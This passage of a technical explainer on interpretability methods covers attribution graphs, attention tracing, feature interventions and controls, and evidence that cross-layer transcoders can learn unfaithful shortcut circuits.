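| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin" fall; "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" fall; Texas hardly changes | – |
| "Say a capital" | – | Words that are not capitals |

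The two paths are therefore largely separate, as expected from the graph. Without Dallas, the model still produces a state capital but can no longer select the correct one.

For a more specific test, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features in the position where the Texas features had been. They then inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places worked too, though some places that are not US states needed stronger activations.

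When the researchers suppressed Haiku's representation of Texas and strengthened that of California, the model answered with California's capital. This is good evidence that Haiku can look up a capital from its representation of a state, because the swap should not have had this effect if the model had only memorised that "Austin" follows "Dallas". It is weaker evidence of how much the original answer depended on that lookup, because the intervention was strong enough to override whatever a memorised link between Dallas and Austin contributed.

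This prompt is also not typical. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### What a graph adds to an activation map

For the angry speaker, an activation map can show that a feature is active on furious emails and inactive on calm ones. A graph of one furious email can show whether the feature's input comes from features for blame and insults, or mostly from features for capital letters and exclamation marks. If it comes mostly from capitals and exclamation marks, the feature may have passed the mapping stage only because they usually appeared together with anger in the test emails. The researcher could check this with a graph of an angry email written in polite, lower-case prose.

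A graph also shows whether the feature affects the output. A feature can track the speaker's anger perfectly and still have almost no influence on whether the model writes "sorry". That would be evidence against the claim that the model uses this feature when it apologises, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because the graph leaves out effects on attention.

The choice of output matters here. A feature may raise the logits of all polite openings, including "sorry" and "thanks", without affecting the choice between them. *Circuit-Tracer* therefore also lets users trace the difference between two logits, in which a contribution to both cancels out. For hypotheses that don't concern a particular word, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the logit with the score of a linear probe,

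S = θ · x

where θ is the probe's direction and x is the stream at one position. The resulting graph shows which features make the concept readable there. With a probe for anger, a researcher could trace what the model's information about the speaker's mood depends on before it has written anything. This covers only the inputs, not whether later layers use the information.

A graph describes a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. In their report, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare graphs to "execution traces" for this reason. They also warn that transcoders can break up geometric structure. For example, other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while graphs of the same task show a collection of lookup features.

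It might seem easier to skip the prompts and read the fixed weights between features, which are the same everywhere. Ameisen and colleagues tried this with a feature for saying the name of a game. Many of its largest weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. With millions of features sharing one stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them by accident. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight V by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

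V′ = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here E is an average over many tokens, and aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target. If the two are never active together, V′ is zero. Far more of the game feature's connections made sense when sorted by V′. But the correction can also promote tiny weights between features that tend to occur together. It also handles suppression badly, because a feature that always switches another off is never active alongside it.

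### Why attention went where it did

Freezing attention leaves out why a head attended to one position and not another, and sometimes that is the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it continued with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" feed directly into features for saying "Sally". This is true, but it doesn't show why the model copied that word and not another. Interpretability researchers had already explained this behaviour in small models in terms of induction heads, which attend to the token that came after an earlier copy of the current one. From the second "Aunt", an induction head attends to "Sally".

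The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because of features on the letter B in the question, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Haiku has features that are active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question, and interventions showed that they were crucial to its answer. But they act by attracting attention, so a graph with frozen attention attributes little of the answer to them. A researcher who relied on that graph might wrongly conclude that the model represents the correct answer but doesn't use it.

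Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's score for attending from one position (the query) to another (the key) is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q and x_k are the streams at the two positions and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If an SAE writes each stream as a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

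aᵢ × bⱼ × (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key, and the v's are the features' directions. For example, activations of 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.5 add 3 to the score. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions, plus those for biases and errors, so Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and read the largest.

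They also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. Between transcoder features several layers apart, information can pass through many different sequences of heads, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the distance. They avoided this by building graphs from SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. With this method, however, effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear, and the edges may hold only for the prompt being studied.

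On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads tended to attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues selected 3% to 10% of the model's heads and steered the "name of an aunt or uncle" features negatively on "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. On the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features for a correct answer, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Moving those features from 1945 to another option shifted the model's choice.

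A model's answer can depend on which attention heads connect its features. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both attribution graphs, fairly similar features on "banana" feed into the judgement, and they don't explain why the answers differ. But the edges go through different heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. An ordinary attribution graph hides this mechanism because it adds the contributions of all heads together.

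The method explains a position's score, but the attention that position gets also depends on the scores of the other positions. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only alternative has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the attention. If the alternative's score rises to 3, "Sally" gets 50%, although its own score hasn't changed. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to identify which competing positions mattered.

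Another approach uses a separate dictionary of features for attention. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replace an attention layer with thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, so a researcher can label it like any other feature. This helps when a model spreads one behaviour over several of its original heads. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe Neuronpedia graphs that include such features, with a new version of the Dallas example. Selecting an attention node lists the pairs of features that made it attend from one position to another.

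A replacement for attention adds its own errors to those of the transcoders. Kamath and colleagues tried two such designs, but the errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the graphs, so they chose SAEs on the residual stream instead. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space itself into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A head's score is high when the query and key align within one of them.

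Researchers can also change the model to make its graphs simpler. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives GPT-2 further training that removes most of its attention connections. Covering 90% of the attribution then takes 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the number of heads fell from more than forty to five, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. But the graphs explain the retrained model, which may have learned a different method from the original, so this approach is better suited to studying how a task can be done than to testing a hypothesis about a model already in use.

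### Where error nodes break the trail

An error node has edges to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so the graph doesn't show where its contribution originated. In the toy graph, an error node contributes 0.7 of the input to "Texas", almost a quarter of the total. That 0.7 might be a second signal from "Dallas" for which the dictionary has no feature, or it might come from the word "capital". If a hypothesis depends on what activates "Texas", the graph is missing that part of the evidence.

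The losses compound along a path. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each step, a researcher can trace 64% of the influence back over two steps and 41% over four. Cross-layer transcoders probably get much better replacement scores than per-layer ones because their paths tend to have fewer steps. The two types miss about as much at each step. On the prompt that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare them, completeness was 0.80 for the cross-layer dictionary and 0.78 for the per-layer ones.

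Tracing works worst on unusual text, such as the scrambled malware request, but it can also fail on ordinary prompts. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues investigated how Haiku had recognised 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seemed to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from the question, so they could not trace the computation any further.

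Better dictionaries help, though recent gains are small. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) sets one limit on active features across all layers of a cross-layer transcoder, rather than a fixed limit for each layer, so that layers with more to represent can use more features. With 360 active features per token and 100 test prompts, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. A JumpReLU dictionary had the second-highest replacement score despite the worst reconstruction, because it used 452 features per token. More active features provide more paths, so replacement scores are only comparable between dictionaries of similar sparsity.

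Training transcoders to reproduce the model's output doesn't necessarily reduce the problem. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that doing this with GPT-2 cut the divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

For testing a single hypothesis, the location of a graph's errors matters more than its average score. A graph with a replacement score of 0.8 is of little use if the missing fifth includes most of the input to the candidate feature, while a score of 0.5 may be good enough if the errors are on parts of the prompt unrelated to the hypothesis. The researcher can check this by listing the candidate's largest inputs before pruning and adding up the share from error nodes. If that share is large, rewording the request in more ordinary language may give a readable graph, provided that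 the model still responds the same way.

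## Testing the feature by changing its activation

An attribution graph leads to predictions about the original model. If the Texas feature helps to produce "Austin", lowering the feature's activation should make "Austin" less likely by changing the features that lie between the two in the graph. To test this, a researcher runs the model on the prompt, changes the Texas feature's activation partway through, and compares the result with an ordinary run.

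Suppose a feature with direction d has activation z, and the researcher wants to change it to z′. With an SAE, the residual stream h becomes

h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

The rest of the stream stays unchanged, including any part the dictionary did not reconstruct. With a transcoder, the researcher makes the same change to the MLP output.

### What each intervention can show

| Intervention | New activation | What an effect suggests | Main weakness |
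|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero | The output depends on this feature | Other features may cover for it |
| Amplification | Higher than on this prompt | Raising the feature is enough to change the output | The model may leave its normal range |
| Negative steering | Below zero | The feature supports this output, perhaps along with others | The opposite direction may have its own meaning |
| Swap | One concept's features down, another's up | The model uses the specific content | The change may override the usual mechanism |

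Ablating a sparse feature rarely takes the model far from its normal range, since the feature's activation is zero on most text. But ablation removes only that feature's contribution to the residual stream. Suppose the stream contains 4d₁ + 5d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with a dot product of 0.3. A later layer that reads along d₁ gets 4 + 1.5 = 5.5. Ablating the first feature reduces this to 1.5. Projecting out d₁ reduces it to 0, but also removes part of the second feature's contribution.

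A researcher can also amplify the feature on prompts where it is inactive. This requires setting the activation directly to a chosen value, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

Ablation often changes the output too little to measure. Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original activations, and they suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism even when the features have the expected role. Changing an activation from 4 to −4 moves the residual stream twice as far as ablation does, which can make up for related features the researcher missed. It can also introduce a different concept. If a model stores two concepts in opposite directions, changing the first from 2 to −2 produces the same activation as the second concept at strength 2. The result of using a negative activation is easier to trust if ablation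 shifts the logits in the same direction by a smaller amount.

Swapping one set of features for another gives the most specific prediction. In the Texas and California example, general damage to the model would have been very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". For the angry speaker, a researcher could replace the anger features with grief features and check whether the reply changes from an apology to condolences.

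### Predicting a pattern of effects

The acronym prompt from the first section, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", shows how to state predictions in advance. In its graph, each of the last three words promotes its own initial, and the initials promote "DAG", partly through features for saying "DA".

| Suppressed features | Should fall | Should change little |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | "Say D", "say DA", "say DAG" | "Say A", "say G" |
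| "Analytics" | "Say A", "say DA", "say DAG" | "Say D", "say G" |
| "Group" | "Say G", "say DAG" | "Say D", "say A", "say DA" |

The right-hand column is needed because general damage to the model could lower the activation of all the features. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features by setting every feature in it to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for each word lowered the activation of the features for its initial, and suppressing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" lowered the activation of "say DA".

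Some of these results were almost certain in advance. With attention frozen, "Digital" affects "say D" through essentially the same fixed calculation that produced the edge in the graph, so lowering "Digital" almost automatically lowers "say D". The experiment mainly tests whether the drop in "say D" then lowers "say DAG" and the probability of "DAG", because those steps depend on the original model's MLP layers. Tests of direct effects on features for a planned word have the same limitation.

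Suppressing "say A" had only a minor effect on the output at this strength, but a clear effect at five times the strength. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the "say A" group contains one feature, while "say D" contains six, and that "say A" affects the output through "say DA". This is a reasonable explanation, but many unrelated features might also affect the output at the higher strength, so the result needs a comparison with random features.

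Interventions can also test whether two paths are separate. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the name and the other from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the name features or the sport features greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had comparatively little effect on the other group of features.

### Choosing the strength

It makes sense to start within the range of activations the feature has in ordinary text. Far above that range, small overlaps between directions can activate unrelated features. Suppose a feature normally reaches 10, and its direction has a dot product of 0.05 with the encoder row of an unrelated feature whose threshold is 3. An activation of 10 adds 0.5 to the unrelated feature's score, which isn't enough to activate it by itself, but an activation of 100 adds 5, which is enough. The output may then change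 because of an interaction that never occurs in normal use.

Ronge and colleagues found that the effect of steering Llama 3.1 8B with a feature could depend heavily on the steering strength. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature, it wrote about soccer at strength 1 and tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee at strength 5 and to tea at strength 6. By strength 8, the grammar had begun to break down.

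These are single continuations, all generated with one random seed, and the researchers present them as examples, not failure rates. If soccer and baseball were already almost equally likely, any small intervention could have changed the answer. Plotting the probabilities of "tennis", "soccer" and "baseball" over a range of strengths would help test this. If the label is right, the probability of "tennis" should start to rise while the feature is still within its normal range, and rise more than it does with random features.

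Other results from the same study show why steering in both directions is useful. Raising the coffee feature from layer 18 made the model choose coffee as its favourite drink, and lowering it removed coffee from a sentence about a Swedish breakfast. Lowering the late-layer feature that activates on both "coffee" and "coffin" changed "coffin" to "casket" in a sentence about a funeral, which matched the feature's activation map rather than its label.

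If a researcher tries many strengths and reports the best one, the result will look better than it should. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a strength for each feature using some of their 20 instructions and scored it on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Random control features need the same tuning.

### Choosing the layers and positions

With an SAE, the researcher usually changes the activations at one layer and lets the model compute every later layer from the result. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle of the model. In early layers it tended to cause chaotic output, and in late layers it had little influence.

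A cross-layer transcoder complicates this because each feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature adds 1 unit to the output of layer 2 and 1 unit to the output of layer 3. Suppose also that in the original model, layer 3 produces its unit in response to layer 2. If the researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2, layer 3 then produces 1 unit in response. Adding the feature's unit at layer 3 as well brings the total to 3 instead of 2.

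Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They take the MLP outputs from the ordinary run, change only the feature's contribution to them, and hold the results fixed over a chosen range of layers. The total in the example is then 2. After the last layer in the range, the model runs normally, so features in later layers can respond to the change.

Features inside the chosen range of layers can't pass on the effect of the intervention, so the choice of range affects the result. "Analytics" affects "DAG" mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range includes those layers, the intervention blocks the path it is meant to test. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that as they extended the range, the effect on "DAG" would level off before layer 13 and then shrink. For each group in the acronym experiment, they used the range with the largest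 effect on the output, so a fair control would also use the range that gives it the largest effect.

The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. This captures indirect effects through those features, but errors can build up because the activations pass through the dictionary repeatedly. The method also relies more on how well the replacement model represents interactions between features. Iterative patching can estimate the feature's total effect, but constrained patching is better for testing a particular edge.

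Ameisen and colleagues also held attention patterns fixed, as in the graph, which would hide the effect of features that act by attracting attention, such as those for the correct option in the multiple-choice example. Running the test once with attention fixed and once with it free to change shows how much of the effect depends on changes in attention.

Which token positions to change depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that a model represents anger at the end of the user's message, the test changes the feature there. But when the model processes later tokens, it can also draw information about anger from earlier positions, so changing the feature at one position may have little effect even if the model uses that information. To test whether a feature can influence a whole reply, Jørgensen and Hansen fixed its activation at every token.

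Changing a feature's activation at every token can also have unintended effects. Ronge and colleagues found features that activate very strongly on the special token that opens a text. One, labelled as about money, had an activation of 156 there. Reversing its sign at every position would cause a very large change at the first token, whether or not the text mentions money. Steering with such features often still had the effect their labels suggested, but the results were somewhat more erratic.

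### Controls

The basic control is to repeat the intervention with random features that are active on the same prompt and at the same position. The interventions should match in how much they change the residual stream, not in the multiplier applied to the activation. If the candidate feature has an activation of 4 and a direction of length 1, multiplying its activation by −1 changes the stream by 8. Applying the same multiplier to a random feature with an activation of 1 and a direction of the same length changes the stream by only 2. To match the candidate, the researcher has to steer the random feature to −7.

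Repeating this with 99 random features gives a simple test, because a candidate no different from the rest would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking first. But almost any feature related to emotion might beat random features at changing an apology, so a feature for the speaker's anger should also have more effect than features for sadness or rudeness.

The researcher should also measure effects on unrelated behaviour. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), the specificity of an ablation is

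specificity = (drop in the target) / (average change in everything else)

A specificity near 1 means the target changed no more than anything else. For the angry speaker, the target might be the logit for "sorry", and the comparison might include the logits for answers to arithmetic questions.

A feature that activates on one concept can still affect several. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Most features carried information about only one of these concepts, but steering them generally changed several, even when the SAEs were trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. Knowing what a feature activates on is therefore not enough to tell whether steering it will change only that concept.

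Finally, the test should include prompts where the hypothesis predicts no effect. For ablation, a good choice is an angry email with a request to count its sentences. The anger feature should be active, but the answer shouldn't depend on it. If ablating the feature changes the count, the feature either does something else or has broader effects than the hypothesis predicts. A calm message is a poor choice because the feature is already inactive, so setting it to zero changes nothing.

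### When ablation has no effect

Ablating a feature can leave the model's chosen word unchanged even though the model uses the feature. Suppose "sorry" leads the next most likely word by 5 logits, and two anger features each contribute 3 to that lead. Ablating either one leaves a lead of 2, so the model still writes "sorry". Ablating both puts "sorry" behind by 1. Someone who ablated one feature at a time and looked only at the word the model wrote would conclude that neither feature mattered, but measuring the logits would reveal both effects.

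Sometimes an intervention barely changes even the logits. Ameisen and colleagues note that components that were inactive on the original prompt can become active and partly offset the intervention. They also found that several mechanisms often contribute to the same result in parallel, so a mechanism can matter without being necessary.

The dictionary may also have spread the concept over many features. Mueller and colleagues found that probes for their four concepts kept improving with access to more features, up to at least 10. Ablating one of those features may leave most of the information in place. Some of the information may also be in the part of the activation that the dictionary didn't reconstruct.

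Before concluding that the model doesn't use a representation, the researcher should confirm that the candidate feature was active, ablate related features together, and repeat the test at other layers and positions. It also helps to run an intervention known to change the output, to check that the method can detect an effect. If ablating the candidate features still doesn't change the output, that is good evidence that the model doesn't use those features, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use a representation spread over features nobody has identified.

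### When a feature matches but never activates

Bal ran the ablation test on a small network where the correct answer was known. The network compresses 32 synthetic concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network's activations and matched each concept to the feature with the closest decoder direction. In one SAE, with 13 active features per input, 17 of the 22 matched features (77%) never activated when their concept was present on its own, so ablating them had no effect.

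That much-quoted figure comes from the weaker of two SAE configurations, which was chosen because it recovered the concepts poorly. The figure also includes all 22 matches, although many fell below the study's cosine similarity threshold of 0.90. In a later run, 18 matches in the weaker SAE met that threshold, and 3 of those (17%) never activated. In the better SAE, which had 4 active features per input, all 22 met it and 2 (9%) never activated.

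The two failures in the better SAE had cosines below −0.999. The network had stored pairs of concepts in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for each pair. ReLU lets that feature activate for only one of the two concepts, so it can't be used to detect the other concept, and ablating it had no effect on that concept. Forcing the feature to a negative value did raise the other concept strongly and specifically, so the feature can still be used to steer it.

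Bal also tested 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only 7 had a matching feature by a looser standard, and 1 of those 7 never activated on the test prompts. Seven features are far too few to estimate how often this happens in real models, but checking whether a feature activates takes very little computation and should come before any ablation.

### Steering without the representation

A direction can have a strong steering effect without representing the concept. For a small change v to the residual stream, the change in a score for the behaviour is approximately g · v, where g is the gradient of that score. Suppose the concept's direction is w = (1, 0) and the gradient is g = (0.2, 1). Adding w raises the score by 0.2. Adding (0, 1) raises it by 1, even though it is perpendicular to w. A method that searches for the largest effect on behaviour will therefore find a direction close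 to g, whichever direction represents the concept.

Many different vectors can also have the same effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found that orthogonal perturbations steered several models almost equally well. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering direction.

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) tested whether steering vectors contain features for the concepts they are meant to steer. The study covered 950 concepts, four ways of making vectors and five layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Shukla used SAEs to split each vector into features and looked for the concept's own features among the top 20. The success rate was at most 0.4%, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed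 behaviour the most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from analytical methods matched some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax.

This is strong evidence against inferring a representation from a successful steering vector. It is less informative about steering with an SAE feature, because Shukla started from vectors and then looked for features. The SAEs could also have caused some of the failures. They may lack a good feature for the concept, or they may handle steering vectors badly because they were trained on ordinary activations.

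Even when an intervention changes information that the model uses, the researcher may have misidentified that information. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes directions in three chat models that encoded the answer the model was about to give, although they had seemed to represent whether a piece of arithmetic was correct. Changing the activations along these directions could turn the models' wrong judgements into right ones. But on new examples, a probe of these directions for the truth did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own judgement was always right.

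Similarly, a feature that seems to represent anger in a message could instead represent the model's decision to apologise. To tell the two apart, a researcher can test the feature on angry messages to which the model doesn't apologise and calm messages to which it does.

A vector can also steer a model well even when its content is hard to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. Some steered with over 90% accuracy, but converting them into token scores with the model's final matrix gave incoherent lists of words. *Steerable but Not Decodable* concludes that these vectors encode instructions for a computation, not its answer. A list of the words a feature promotes is therefore a poor test if the feature might control how the model processes a task.

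### Features that do what their labels say

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, became the standard reference for how badly SAE features steer. Its creators concluded that even simple baselines outperformed them, and that prompting worked much better. A judging model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

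and it is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of a China feature that made Gemma 2 9B answer a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The text got full marks for the concept and zero overall, because it ignored the question. For practical control that is a fair score, but as a test of whether the feature concerns China it is misleading.

AxBench also relied on automatic labels and used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the features and labels they had found with Stack Exchange tags, and tuned the strength for each feature. With these changes, the overall scores on several forums came close to AxBench's result for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap on the concept rating mostly closed.

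The full procedure also filtered features by a measure of their influence on the output, and this filter could have explained the success. Removing it made only a modest difference, so features chosen just because they activated on posts about a topic also tended to make the model write about that topic. With the activation of an alcohol feature raised, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly.

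The method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with public SAEs, and the judge sometimes gave a score of zero when the concept was plainly present. Topics such as baseball are an easy case, since a feature that only makes baseball words more likely would score well. The study is weaker evidence that steering would work for a feature representing the speaker's anger or being tested.

A good label doesn't guarantee that a feature will steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by interpretability and by steering performance. The rank correlation was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time. When they selected the features with the largest effect on the model's confidence in its next token, the correlation disappeared. These results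 are averages over whole SAEs, so they can't show whether a particular well-tested feature will steer as expected.

The best evidence for features with a specific role comes from work on grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained probes for the grammatical concepts that language marks, such as number, gender and tense, and found the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

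Ablating every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop. On average, different grammatical categories had only 13.9% of their multilingual features in common. Singular number and masculine gender had 40.6% in common, which is unsurprising because many languages mark both with a single word ending.

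These ablations show what the probes rely on but not what the model relies on, so Brinkmann and colleagues used the same features to change tense, gender and number while the model translated between languages. They report precise changes to the intended concept with few side effects on the others. This is a demanding test, because features found by probing labelled sentences had to work in a different task. But some of the activations they used were well outside the normal range, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the features can control grammar than it is of how much ordinary translation depends on them.

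## Checking the traced circuit against the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which is built to produce the same output as the original model. But a transcoder can produce the right MLP outputs through steps the MLP doesn't take, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. A graph is faithful to the extent that the original model also takes the steps the graph shows.

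Matching outputs can't establish that the traced circuit and the model use the same mechanism. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, so it can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently. Interventions are better evidence because researchers measure their effects in the original model. But they only partly solve the problem, since the features being changed still come from the transcoder.

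### How well the replacement model predicts the original

The simplest check is to measure how often the full replacement model and the original model agree on the most likely next token. Ameisen and colleagues found that they agreed about half the time on fairly hard prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B on its own task prompts. The models, dictionaries and prompts all differ, so the gap doesn't show that one dictionary is better. A researcher needs to measure agreement on the prompts that will test the hypothesis.

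Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether graphs predict the effects of ablation. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, so graphs are a good guide to which features most affect which others. But the comparison didn't account for whether an effect was positive or negative, and direct effects that the intervention almost guarantees probably raised the correlation.

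A more demanding test makes the same change in both models and compares what happens afterwards. One layer later, the two resulting changes in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If u is the change in the local replacement model, v is the change in the original, and both have the same length, then

‖u − v‖² / ‖v‖² = 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

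An error of 0 would be a perfect prediction, and predicting no change would give an error of 1. The discrepancies then compounded over later layers. The direction of the predicted change became less accurate gradually, while its size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales the stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster after that.

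A claim that one feature activates another a layer or two later is therefore more reliable than a claim about a path through ten layers. The published case studies did better than these averages suggest, but by a looser standard. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

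In a language model, nobody knows the true steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at ICML 2026, therefore uses a toy network with known weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers. The first computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

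and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The same goes for g and h. The sum is therefore 2 only when both XORs are true, which is the only case where i is 1.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features did all the work and wrote the second layer's output directly. Four of them recognised the four inputs for which the answer is true, like entries in a lookup table. One step is enough for this. For example,

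ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and it is 0 on the other 15 inputs.

The resulting graph connects the inputs directly to the answer. If the graph were accurate, removing e, f, g and h between the two layers would leave i unchanged, but in the real network, removing them would make i always 0. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network captured both steps.

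The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty on a feature grows with its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder directions joined into one vector. If one feature writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four features that each write one of those directions have a total length of 4. A TopK rule counts only active features, so the extra directions add no penalty. A lookup table usually needs more features than a step-by-step computation, but the penalty depends on how many are active at once, and the toy transcoder needed only one on each of the four true inputs.

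The evidence from language models is less direct. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as the later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had about the same number in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer features' contribution to the top token came almost entirely from the first two layers, whereas the contribution from per-layer features built up steadily through the model. Some of this shift toward early layers would occur even in a faithful cross-layer transcoder, because it is designed to replace a chain of near-identical features with one early feature. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of the Gemma result.

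One example suggests that the cross-layer graph is missing a step the model uses. Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, features for forms of the word "sell" and features for lists of present-tense verbs both contribute to this answer. The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Lowering their activations changed the answer from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features, and made the answer look like a memorised link from the licence's words to "sell".

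### What the objections leave standing

When this work first appeared online, some readers doubted that an unfaithful circuit matters unless it makes wrong predictions on new inputs. The lookup formula does make a wrong prediction when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0. The original network gives 1, while the formula and its three counterparts all give 0. The researchers also replied that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. To test a hypothesis about an intermediate representation, we need to know which method the network uses.

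Another reader thought the licence example might reflect just one missing feature. The researchers answered that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, but agreed that they needed more cases. A third reader had already tried applying the penalty separately to each layer's decoder direction in a transcoder for Qwen 3, which removes the reduced penalty for writing to several layers. This barely changed how unevenly the active features were spread. The trial was informal, but it is evidence against the reduced penalty being the main cause of the unevenness in real models. The researchers also accept that Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

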